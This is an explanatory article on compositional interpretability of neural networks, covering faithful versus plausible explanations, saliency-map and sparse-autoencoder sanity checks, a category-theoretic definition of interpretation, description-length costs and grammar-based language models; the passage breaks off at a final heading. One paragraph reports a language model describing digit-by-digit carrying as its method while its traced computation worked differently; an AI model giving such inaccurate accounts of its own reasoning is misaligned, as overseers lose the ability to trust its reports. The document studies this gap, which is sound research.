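# Compositional interpretations of neural networks and whether the network implements them

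## What a compositional interpretation claims, and how it can be wrong

A compositional interpretation explains a neural network by dividing it into parts, giving each part a meaning that a person can understand, and deriving the network's behaviour from those meanings and the way the parts connect. Such explanations are part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A compositional interpretation can predict every output correctly and still describe a computation that the network does not perform.

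A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed numbers called weights and adds up the products. It then usually applies a simple function, such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results on. These intermediate results are called activations. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them little by little until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

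Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can read every weight of a neural network exactly, repeat every experiment perfectly and overwrite any activation, yet still not know how the network solves its task.

### Parts, wiring and meanings

In the study of language, the principle of compositionality holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Philosophers usually credit it to Gottlob Frege, though he never stated it explicitly. Richard (1998), in *Compositionality*, gives the example "black dog", whose meaning comes entirely from "black", "dog" and the syntax that joins them. If all of English works this way, that helps explain how people with finite minds can understand infinitely many sentences. Whether human languages are compositional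 is disputed, and idioms are an obvious difficulty.

The principle also leaves open what a meaning is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often apply it to whatever a theory of meaning assigns to expressions. This makes it easy to extend to neural networks, where the "meaning" of a part can be the function it computes. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue that this is useful in practice, because if the principle holds for a network under some division into parts, researchers can study the parts separately, combine what they learn into an account of the whole, and trace any behaviour back to the parts that produce it.

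The syntax of a model is its parts and their wiring. Its semantics is what the parts, and the whole, compute. Two networks with identical wiring but different weights have the same syntax and different semantics, and so does a single network before and after training. People can also assign meanings to the parts. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) describes an imagined image model with an internal variable V. Someone might say that V stands for brightness, with V = 0 meaning dark and V = 1 meaning bright. A person adds these meanings, which are not in the wiring diagram or the numbers. In an ordinary neural network, the individual neurons may have no such meaning.

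According to Gauderis and colleagues, people who label a network's parts by looking at the wiring alone may give different and misleading names to two parts that compute exactly the same thing, and people who look at behaviour alone may give the same explanation to two mechanisms that work differently inside. The paper's formal definition requires the two kinds of interpretation to agree.

### Two ways to add three numbers

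Two mechanisms can behave alike but differ inside. For example, two programs can add three numbers a, b and c in different orders. The front-first program computes (a+b)+c, and the back-first program computes a+(b+c). On the input 2, 3, 4, both output 9, but the front-first program has an intermediate value of 5 and the back-first program has one of 7.

Programs that add a, b and c with the brackets in different places give the same output on every input, because the placement of brackets never affects a sum. If a, b and c are single digits, there are only a thousand possible inputs. A researcher could check all of them, find agreement every time, and learn nothing about which program was running.

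We can tell the two programs apart by changing their intermediate values. On the input 1, 1, 1, both programs compute the intermediate value 2. If we overwrite the intermediate value with this 2 during the run on 2, 3, 4 and let the rest of the program continue as usual, the front-first program adds c and outputs 2 + 4 = 6, while the back-first program adds a and outputs 2 + 2 = 4.

| Program | Intermediate value on 2, 3, 4 | Output | Output after setting the intermediate value to 2 |
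|---|---|---|---|
| Front-first, (a+b)+c | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Back-first, a+(b+c) | 7 | 9 | 4 |

An intervention means setting an internal state by hand and letting everything after it run normally. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used this same task of adding three numbers to introduce a method for testing explanations of networks. The method swaps in an internal state from another input (an interchange intervention) and compares the network's output with the output the proposed algorithm predicts.

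A single swap can fail to distinguish two programs, as an example from Geiger and colleagues happens to show. They take the input 1, 2, 3 and replace the intermediate sum with the one from 4, 5, 6. The front-first program then gives (4 + 5) + 3 = 12, but a back-first program, given the corresponding swap, also gives 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. The results match whenever the first and last numbers change by the same amount from one input to the other. Geiger and colleagues require agreement for every pair of inputs before they draw a conclusion, and the back-first program quickly fails that test.

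### Faithful or merely convincing

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation has behavioural faithfulness when it produces the same outputs as the model for the same inputs. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. A front-first explanation of a back-first program has perfect behavioural faithfulness but poor explanatory faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness is a matter of degree because an explanation will rarely match a large network exactly, and may match it well on some inputs and badly on others.

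The gap also appears in large language models. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features worked like a lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and others did the actual calculation. When asked to explain its answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying. That method gives the right sum, so a reader who checked only the answer would have no reason to doubt the explanation. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on language models that write out their reasoning rely on the written reasoning as an account of the underlying computation. They used another language model to classify the papers.

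The schoolbook account is attractive because it is familiar, and familiarity depends on the reader as much as on the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and they insist on distinguishing it from faithfulness. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

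Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation's practical usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

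They also identify the assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, without defending them. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The addition programs are a counterexample. A method that correctly gave those two programs different explanations would fail any test built on this assumption.

### Saliency maps and the sanity checks of 2018

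A post-hoc explanation accounts for a finished model's outputs without tying the account to the model's internal parts. Tull and colleagues list three common kinds. Shapley values rank the input features by importance, counterfactual explanations give a small change to the input that would have changed the output, and saliency maps shade the regions of an image that supposedly mattered to the decision. A saliency map of a bird photograph looks right because it tends to highlight the bird.

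In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps that look right reflect what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map stays the same, the map cannot be showing what the trained network had learned.

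Several methods failed. Guided Backpropagation works backwards from the output to see how each pixel affects it, discarding negative influences on the way. Its maps didn't change no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled, and neither did the maps of a related method, Guided GradCAM. The plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the output, did change, and so did GradCAM's coarser maps. The maps from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, changed only in part. The outline of the bird remained visible, but the pattern of positive and negative contributions broke down almost at once.

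In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit. The researchers also found that the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model, closely resembled some of the maps.

The verdict on particular methods is now less secure, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, gave visibly different maps for a random network, and passed the test.

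Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test gives high scores to maps that change after the weights are scrambled, so a map of pure noise does extremely well. They also showed that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the activity below intact, so an accurate map should look partly the same afterwards. For example, if the lower layers barely respond to a stretch of lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake important. When the researchers blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and watched the prediction, Guided Backpropagation beat the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 ranking.

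So the check is a poor way to rank methods, but it is still useful as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing it as necessary for anything called an explanation but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still give users none of the information they need. Given the 2021 result, a failure on a single task should probably count as a warning rather than a refutation.

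Researchers have since run similar checks on methods that look inside the network, such as the sparse autoencoder, and found the same problem as with saliency maps. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few "features" from a large stock, in the hope that each feature will stand for one concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each feature and tried to use the description to identify where the feature was active. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, even though their features differed. Features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few particular words,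 and they did not grow more abstract in later layers as those in the trained models did.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, reports less discouraging results. The trained model beat the random one clearly on most measures but only slightly on automated interpretability. The two results are compatible, and both suggest that a readable description is the weakest available evidence for an interpretation.

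The other signs have weaknesses too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. On artificial data with known true features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation.

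*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It collects similar false positives from interpretability research, including some from methods that rely on interventions. It argues that these arise because a large network often contains several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so incompatible accounts can all fit. Comparison with a random network catches some of these errors, though the paper calls that a low bar.

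### Wrong parts, wrong meanings, unused parts

A compositional interpretation claims more than a saliency map does, and it can be wrong in more specific ways. For example, it can name the wrong parts. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, in a single step, using one unit that gives each input a weight of 1. The network never computes a+b or b+c, so an explanation that begins "first it adds a and b" describes a step that doesn't exist. Gauderis and colleagues see no guarantee that layer boundaries, which look like the natural places to divide a large network, match the steps of the computation, because the same computation can take many layers or few. If the division is wrong, the description of each piece may be correct, but together the descriptions may not explain the whole network.

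An interpretation can also identify real parts of a program but give them the wrong meanings. The back-first program has one intermediate value, b+c. Someone who labels it "a+b" has found a real part but misread it. Careless testing can miss the mistake, because a+b and b+c are equal whenever a equals c, which is true for 100 of the 1,000 single-digit inputs.

Finally, a part may exist and carry exactly the information its label describes, but the network may not use it. Geiger and colleagues constructed such a network with three internal units, which compute a+b, a+b+c and c. On the input 2, 3, 4, they hold 5, 9 and 4. The output layer gives them weights of 0, 1 and 0, so the output is the middle unit's value, 9. A probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from the activations, would recover a+b from the first unit without error. But if we overwrite the 5 in that unit with a 2, the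 output stays at 9, whereas the front-first program would give 6.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following earlier work by Harding, set three conditions for saying that an activation represents something. The activation must carry information about that thing, the network must use the information in its task, and changing the information in the activation must be able to make the network mistake one input for another. The unit that holds a+b meets only the first condition.

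## A classifier of animals and colours: the formal definition

A reader can catch a misnamed part in a three-digit addition program by reading it, but not in a network with thousands of parts, so researchers need a definition they can check one part at a time. Gauderis and colleagues offer one in the language of category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies processes by how they combine. Their running example is an imagined classifier small enough to work out by hand.

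The classifier takes 64 numbers describing an animal and returns four scores, two for kinds of animal (such as cat and dog) and two for colours. The inputs are split into groups of 8, 24 and 32. A shared layer condenses the groups of 8 and 24 into four numbers, which an animal head turns into the animal scores. A colour head computes the colour scores from the same four numbers and the group of 32. Every part is linear, meaning each output is a weighted sum of the part's inputs, so a table of weights (a matrix) describes it completely.

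In the example, the learned weights keep animal recognition and colour scoring separate. The colour scores therefore don't depend on whatever the network uses to recognise the animal, although they seem to from the wiring alone.

### Wires and boxes

A string diagram shows a process as boxes joined by wires. Each wire stands for a variable, such as the group of 24 inputs, and each box for a step that turns the variables on its incoming wires into those on its outgoing wires. When two boxes are joined in sequence, the output of the first becomes the input of the second. If f turns A into B and g turns B into C, then g∘f ("g after f") turns A into C. When two boxes are placed in parallel, written f⊗g, each works on its own wires. A wire can also split, which copies a value, or stop, which discards it. In the classifier, the animal head follows the shared layer in sequence, and the wire from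 the shared layer splits to reach both heads.

The process a drawing represents depends only on how its boxes and wires are connected. Sliding a box along its wire or bending the wire leaves the process unchanged, and each such move matches a step of algebra, so a redrawing can serve as a proof. The front-first and back-first addition programs still have different drawings, and bending wires cannot turn one into the other without an extra equation stating that the placement of brackets in a sum makes no difference.

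Tull and colleagues use diagrams to show which inputs cannot affect which outputs. If no path of wires leads from an input to an output, the input has no influence on that output, whatever the boxes contain. But a path does not guarantee influence. For example, the classifier's diagram has a path from the first 32 inputs through the shared layer to the colour scores, but the weights at the end of that path may all be zero.

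### From a drawing to a function

A drawing with empty boxes computes nothing. Tull and colleagues define a compositional model as a diagram together with a rule, written ⟦·⟧, that assigns a set of possible values to each wire and a function to each box. (The boxes can also hold probability tables or quantum operations.) The rule must preserve structure:

⟦g∘f⟧ = ⟦g⟧∘⟦f⟧ and ⟦f⊗g⟧ = ⟦f⟧⊗⟦g⟧

The function of a combined diagram is the combination of the functions of its pieces. Category theorists call a map that preserves structure in this way a functor. In the classifier, the shared layer is a 4 × 32 matrix and the animal head is a 2 × 4 matrix. Multiplying the head by the shared layer gives the 2 × 32 matrix that maps the inputs to the animal scores.

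The boxes and wiring determine the function of the whole, but different diagrams can represent the same function. We can draw the classifier as one box holding a 4 × 64 matrix, or as hundreds of boxes holding one weight each. Tull and colleagues accept that every neural network is a compositional model in this sense, and that drawing it as one explains nothing by itself.

A refinement turns one diagram into another, usually more detailed, by replacing each box with a piece of diagram that computes the same function, exactly or within a stated error. How much it preserves depends on the starting diagram. If that diagram follows the network's layers, the refinement preserves the function of each layer. If it is a single box, the refinement preserves only the overall function, so both addition programs are valid refinements of one box that adds three numbers. Gauderis and colleagues sort existing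 interpretability methods by how tightly each one ties the new parts to the old ones. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) states a similar part-by-part condition for relations between a detailed model and a simpler one.

### Two labellings that must agree

Tull and colleagues define an interpretation as two maps into a collection of "human-friendly" terms. The abstract interpretation labels the wires and boxes, and the concrete interpretation labels the values and functions that fill them.

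The example is a model of how slippery the ground outside a house gets. The season determines how much the sprinkler runs and how much rain falls, these together determine how wet the ground is, and wetness determines slipperiness. The abstract interpretation labels one wire "sprinkler". In the concrete interpretation, 0 on this wire means "off", 1 means "on", and 5 on the rain wire means 5 mm of rain. Either interpretation may leave things unlabelled.

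Where both maps apply, they must agree. Gauderis and colleagues write the condition as

I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧

I_S labels a part by its place in the diagram, and I_C labels it by what it computes. Looking up a box's label directly must give the same label as finding the box's function and then looking up the label of that function. In mathematical terms, this diagram of maps must commute.

Tull and colleagues let the concrete labels depend on the wire, which the formula leaves out, because the value 0.5 can be a brightness on one wire and a size on another. The toy classifier needs this dependence because its animal scores and colour scores are both pairs of numbers and would otherwise have to share one label.

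Agreement does exclude some mistakes, because two boxes with the same inputs, outputs and weights cannot have different names. Someone who decides that the weights 0, 1 and 1 on a, b and c mean "adds b and c" cannot label another unit with those weights "adds a and b". In an extended abstract of their paper, Gauderis and colleagues conclude that the condition rules out "just-so stories that fit behaviour alone".

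The interpreter chooses both maps, and the condition does not require either of them to be right. For example, someone could label the animal head "detects rain" and declare that a matrix with these weights means "detects rain", and the two routes would agree. Any set of labels passes in this way, as long as parts that compute the same thing on the same kinds of wires have the same name. Leaving the functions unlabelled is even easier, since Tull and colleagues require agreement only where a concrete label exists.

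Gauderis and colleagues themselves describe the least informative case, in which every part has the label "a mathematical function". The labels are true and the two routes agree, but the reader learns nothing.

The definition also doesn't require rules for combining human terms, which are needed to derive the meaning of the whole from the labels of its parts. Tull and colleagues call an interpretation with such rules functorial. They leave functorial interpretations for later work because the terms people use for most AI models are not organised well enough. Gauderis and colleagues treat functorial interpretation as an ideal that they relax in practice.

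### Rebuilding a part from its label

To exclude empty labels, Gauderis and colleagues add a condition called compositional faithfulness: a label must contain enough detail to rebuild the part. Let I(f) be the label of part f, and let I* be a rule that turns labels back into functions. An interpretation is compositionally faithful within an error ε if

d(⟦f⟧, I*(I(f))) ≤ ε for every part f

where d measures the distance between the real function and the rebuilt one.

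For example, a unit in a trained adding network might have weights of 0.02, 0.99 and 1.01 on a, b and c. The label "adds b and c" translates into the weights 0, 1 and 1. If d is the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights, then d is about 0.024, so the label passes at ε = 0.05 and fails at ε = 0.01. The label "adds a and b" translates into 1, 1 and 0, which is 1.41 away. I* must translate the label "a mathematical function" into the same function every time, so that label cannot fit two parts that differ by more than 2ε.

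The result depends on how one measures distance. Gauderis and colleagues note that a measure taken over ordinary data checks only how a part behaves on the inputs it usually receives. To check causal claims, the measure must cover states that researchers set by intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the general point in a maxim they call Dmitry's Koan, that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that one must choose what precision means.

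The definition still has a loophole, because it requires only that some rule I* exist. Someone could name the classifier's parts "part one", "part two" and "part three" and use as I* a dictionary that lists each part's exact weights under its name. The error would be zero, but the reader would learn nothing from the names. To close the loophole, I* must be fixed in advance, for example as the ordinary meaning of the words.

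The other trivial solution is to use the full weight matrix as the label. This label lets us rebuild the part perfectly, but it is the same table of numbers the reader started with. It will always get the best score if the definition measures only faithfulness, so the definition must also penalise long explanations.

### Ten parts, each off by a hundredth

Gauderis and colleagues argue that rebuilding every part necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This follows from the structure-preserving rule when ε is zero, but when ε is greater than zero it depends on how later parts affect the errors from earlier ones.

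Suppose a network applies f and then g, and call the rebuilt versions f̂ and ĝ. Each rebuilt part is within ε of the real one on every input. Suppose also that g stretches differences by at most a factor L, so that two inputs a certain distance apart give outputs at most L times as far apart. Then, for any input x,

|g(f(x)) − ĝ(f̂(x))| ≤ |g(f(x)) − g(f̂(x))| + |g(f̂(x)) − ĝ(f̂(x))| ≤ Lε + ε

The term Lε is the error in f after it has passed through g, and the other ε is the error in g itself. For n parts in a row, each stretching differences by at most L, the same argument gives

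ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With ten parts, ε = 0.01 and L = 2, the sum in brackets is 1,023 and the bound is 10.23, about a thousand times the error allowed in any one part. About half of the bound comes from the first part, whose error doubles nine times and reaches 5.12.

This can happen with ten parts in a row that each double their input and add 0.01, if each is labelled "doubles". Each label is off by only 0.01, but on the input 0 the explanation predicts 0 and the network returns 10.23. If the network outputs "yes" whenever the result is above 5, the explanation gives the wrong answer. On the input 1, the explanation predicts 1,024 and the network returns 1,034.23, an error of only 1%, so how much the error matters depends on the task. If each part halved differences instead (L = ½), the total error would stay below 0.02 however many parts there were.

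So the paper's claim needs a limit on stretching, which one would have to establish for each network. It also needs d to cover f̂(x), where the derivation compares g with ĝ. This value comes from the explanation, and the real network may never produce it. If d covers only ordinary data, it does not limit the error at f̂(x).

*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires an error measure to be well-behaved when transformations are combined. In its framework, if one transformation between causal models has error e and the next has error e′, the two together have an error of at most e + e′, with no stretching factor applied to either. This result concerns translations from one model to another and does not automatically extend to the parts inside a network. A simpler remedy is to compare the rebuilt whole with the network directly, as Gauderis and colleagues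 do when they allow a refinement to be approximate.

### Counting the bits

Gauderis and colleagues measure an explanation's length using the principle of minimum description length from statistics. This principle favours the model that gives the shortest total message, counting both the model and the corrections needed to recover the data from it. They treat the network's function as the data and the explanation as the model. They then set a limit on unfaithfulness and look for the shortest explanation within it.

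Length here is the representation cost plus the interpretation cost. The representation cost is the number of bits needed to write down the diagram and the function in each box. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to connect those functions with human ideas. The total is an upper bound on the length of the explanation, because anyone who has the diagram, the functions and the rule for labelling them can write the explanation out.

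In the paper's classifier example, each weight adds 8 bits to the representation cost, and each box or wire adds 16. Drawn as one box, the classifier has an input wire, an output wire and 4 × 64 = 256 weights. The drawing takes 3 × 16 = 48 bits and the weights take 256 × 8 = 2,048 bits, for a total of 2,096 bits.

The diagram with a shared layer and two heads has three boxes and seven wires, which together take 160 bits. The shared layer has 4 × 32 = 128 weights, the animal head has 2 × 4 = 8 and the colour head has 2 × 36 = 72. These 208 weights take 1,664 bits, so the diagram and its weights take 1,824 bits in total.

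The refinement then removes the wire from the shared layer to the colour head. This saves 16 bits for the wire and 64 bits for the eight weights that the colour head applied to it, leaving 1,744 bits.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits for drawing | Bits for weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 3 | 256 | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Shared layer feeding both heads | 10 | 208 | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
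| Shared layer feeding only the animal head | 9 | 200 | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

Removing the wire preserves the function only if its eight weights are zero, or at least cancel out for every set of four numbers that the shared layer can produce. If one weight were 0.5, the others were zero, and the matching number from the shared layer were 2, the cut would change a colour score by 1. The step from one box to three has a similar condition. The three-box diagram has no path from the last 32 inputs to the animal scores, so the 64 weights that connect them in the big matrix must be zero. Someone has to check both conditions in the weights before claiming the savings.

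Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits per item matters less than the direction of the change. That is true of cutting the wire, which removes items and adds none. But going from one box to three removes 48 weights and adds seven boxes and wires, so at 55 bits per box or wire it would make the description longer. Even at 16 bits per box, splitting the big matrix into 256 boxes of one weight each would take 4,096 bits for the boxes alone.

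The parsimony criterion combines the two costs. A refinement that lowers the representation cost makes the total description no longer than before if and only if

decrease in representation cost ≥ increase in interpretation cost

This is the sum of the two costs, rearranged. In the example, cutting the wire is worthwhile if it adds no more than 80 bits to the interpretation cost. Gauderis and colleagues judge that it adds nothing, which is plausible, since a colour head that reads only its own inputs should be easier to explain. But they give no figure for the interpretation cost, so anyone applying the criterion to a real network has to rely on judgement.

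Under the same counting rules, a diagram that the paper does not consider has a shorter description. Once the wire is gone, the shared layer serves only the animal head, so their two matrices can be multiplied into one, which reduces their weights from 136 to 64. The classifier then has two boxes, five wires and 128 weights, and takes 112 + 1,024 = 1,136 bits rather than 1,744. This diagram is also a valid refinement of the one-box diagram.

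But if the network does compute four numbers in a shared layer, the shorter diagram omits a step that the network performs. Gauderis and colleagues could reply that layers are only an implementation choice, but the shorter diagram would still be a less faithful explanation. We also cannot use length to choose between the two addition programs, because they have the same number of boxes, wires and weights.

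### Optimism and sparsity

Shorter descriptions are not obviously easier for people to understand. Gauderis and colleagues appeal to a conjecture from Ayonrinde and Jaburi called the weak principle of explanatory optimism. Roughly, it holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligence that has learned real regularities about the world. The strong version extends this to all of the important behaviour. Both versions apply only to intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave to later work to define. They also say that they do not argue that the conjecture is true. It would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to the computation but cannot be explained to a person.

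Gauderis and colleagues build this optimism into how they count bits. An encoding scheme can give its shortest codes to diagrams that people are likely to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If a shorter code never goes with a higher interpretation cost, every refinement that saves bits meets the parsimony criterion. This guarantee is valid but nearly circular, since it assumes the link between brevity and understanding that one hoped to establish. They acknowledge that the simple code in the worked example does not satisfy this assumption.

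None of the paper's theorems depends on the conjecture. Gauderis and colleagues suggest that if a network has no parts simple enough for humans to understand, the lack of a successful compression will show it. In practice, a failed search could just as well mean that the search was poor.

Tull and colleagues are less hopeful about finding meanings in a finished network. They see no reason why a network trained only to do well at a task should use human concepts. They also point out that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units, encourages a network to spread information over many units instead of keeping each concept in one place. For high-stakes uses, they would rather people build models out of interpretable parts from the start.

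The framework also assumes that a good diagram will not be impossibly large. It relies on *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025), which proves that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. This means that the function can be built from smaller functions, each depending on only a few variables, and that the number of these smaller functions grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs.

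Deep networks can take advantage of a function's compositional structure. To approximate a compositional function of d inputs to within an error of ε, a network with a single hidden layer may need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ parameters, while a deep network that mirrors the function's structure needs on the order of dε⁻². For 100 inputs and an error of 0.1, that is roughly 10¹⁰⁰ parameters compared with 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

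This theorem is of limited help with explanation. Its proof translates a computation into a circuit of logic gates with a few inputs each. The resulting diagram has a manageable number of boxes, but that can still mean thousands of gates, which a person may find no easier to understand than thousands of weights. The theorem also shows only that a sparse decomposition of the function exists. Danhofer and colleagues stress that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, some functions of this kind are practically impossible to learn from input-output examples. Even when training succeeds, the network may compute the function in some other way.

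Gauderis and colleagues do not test any of this on a trained network. They specify only the sizes of the classifier's matrices, and they leave the automatic search for good refinements to future work.

### A rival definition by symmetries

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that existing definitions, including the one by Tull and colleagues, provide neither a formal way to test whether a model is interpretable nor principles for designing one that is. They propose four conditions, which they call symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation.

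Inference equivariance requires that a user can predict the model's outputs. If the user translates the input into their own terms and applies their mental model, they must get the same answer as they would by running the real model and translating its output. Checking this for every input is infeasible even for tiny images, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. Information invariance is meant to make the check practical by requiring a much smaller set of variables that keeps all the information in the input that is relevant to the output.

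Concept-closure invariance requires the model and the user to share a vocabulary, so a variable for "black" must apply to the same objects as the user's word. Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a family that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A weighted sum cannot represent this function, so a model that computes it is interpretable to a researcher who can also reason about nonlinear functions, but not to a student who can think only in weighted sums.

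Three of Barbiero and colleagues' four conditions refer explicitly to a particular user. This is their answer to critics who argue that interpretability depends too much on the user for a general definition to be possible. The conditions are strict enough to exclude methods that score individual input features, decision trees that work on raw pixels, and sparse autoencoders in which the links between concepts can take any form.

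Gauderis and colleagues, whose paper was accepted at the same workshop in 2026, reply that such conditions suit the design of new models but are hard to apply to existing networks, because nothing makes those networks satisfy them. They prefer to grade explanations on a scale. They also argue that their principles lead to similar requirements. In their account, predictable outputs follow from the structure-preserving maps, a low representation cost removes irrelevant information, a low interpretation cost brings the model's concepts closer to the user's, and separating wiring from function meets the requirement for structure.

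The match on structure is weak, because the student still cannot follow an "exclusive or" model after its wiring is separated from its functions. One cannot tell the two addition programs apart by predicting their outputs, and Barbiero and colleagues agree that prediction is necessary but not sufficient. Compositional faithfulness can distinguish the programs, because one cannot rebuild a box that adds b and c from the label "adds a and b". This works only if the diagram follows the steps that the program actually takes.

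## Language models built from grammar: decomposition by construction

When people build a model from named parts, they don't have to search for the parts afterwards. The best-known models of this kind are simple and are called intrinsically interpretable. A linear model is a single weighted sum, so each weight shows how strongly one input counts. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests. In an example from Tull and colleagues, a tree that predicts bicycle rentals first checks whether at most 400 days have passed since 2011. If so, it checks whether at most 100 have passed; if not, it checks whether the temperature is at least 11 degrees. A drawing of the tree shows every step of the procedure. Interpretability also depends on size, and people usually call a linear model interpretable only if few of its weights are nonzero.

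Language is harder because every text has its own structure. Two related kinds of model, DisCoCat and DisCoCirc, take that structure from grammar.

### From a sentence to a story

DisCoCat, short for "distributional compositional categorical", gives every word a grammatical type. A noun has the type n. A transitive verb has the type nʳ·s·nˡ, which means it forms a sentence, s, when it has a noun on each side. The types in "Alice plays football" are n·(nʳ·s·nˡ)·n. The pairs n·nʳ and nˡ·n cancel, leaving s.

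The cancellations also fix the calculation. Each noun is a list of numbers, and the verb is a table with three indices. The k-th number in the meaning of the sentence is

Σᵢ Σⱼ Aliceᵢ · playsᵢₖⱼ · footballⱼ

If "Alice" is (1, 0) and "football" is (0, 1), this sum picks out the verb's entries for i = 1 and j = 2. Researchers are still developing the approach, and *Mu-DisCoCat* (2026) uses it to match images with captions on quantum processors. But DisCoCat cannot combine one sentence with the next.

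DisCoCirc can combine several sentences into one diagram because it treats a sentence as something that changes the people and things it mentions. Each person or thing has a wire that runs through the whole story, and each verb is a box on one or more wires. For the story "Bob walks north. Alice follows Bob.", we draw one wire for Alice and one for Bob, running from top to bottom. The box "walks north" is on Bob's wire. Below it, the box "follows" spans both wires. A third sentence would add another box underneath.

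In *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024) turn such drawings into programs for a quantum computer, with one qubit (the quantum counterpart of a bit) for each person. They also work out by hand what perfect boxes would do if north and south were the only directions. The perfect "follows" box replaces the follower's direction with a copy of the other person's. If the pair's possible outcomes are listed as north–north, north–south, south–north and south–south, our story ends in the state (1, 0, 0, 0).

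Suppose the question is whether Alice is going in the same direction as Bob. The model compares the final state with a state for each answer:

- same direction: (1/√2, 0, 0, 1/√2)
- not the same direction: (0, 1/√2, 1/√2, 0)

We find the overlap between two of these states by multiplying their matching entries, adding the products and squaring the total. The story has an overlap of 1/2 with "same direction" and 0 with "not the same direction", so the answer is yes. If the story had other characters, the model would discard their wires before comparing the states.

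### What the construction guarantees

A trained DisCoCirc model runs exactly the boxes in its diagram, so an explanation based on the diagram can only include steps the model takes. The word "follows" uses the same learned parameters wherever it appears. Duneau and colleagues replace every name with "person", so only the wires distinguish Alice from Bob.

*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) distinguishes two senses in which a model can be compositional. Let e be the map that turns a story into its diagram. A model M is semantically compositional if M = g∘e for some structure-preserving map g from diagrams to answers, even if nobody can write g down. It is syntactically compositional if we have g explicitly, in which case we can also work out what g assigns to fragments that are not stories, such as "to the park".

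Duneau asks for the stronger property because of cases like a dictionary that lists every story with its correct answer. A grammatical account might fit all the dictionary's answers, but it would be a post-hoc explanation with no bearing on how the dictionary works. Strictly speaking, having g does not solve this problem, since the equation M = g∘e compares only outputs and the dictionary satisfies it as well as a DisCoCirc model does. Duneau therefore explains only models that actually run the decomposition, which DisCoCirc models do by construction.

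Each box is named before training, when its parameters are still arbitrary. Nothing in the construction guarantees that the "follows" box, for example, will learn what "follows" means.

### Arguing from the drawing

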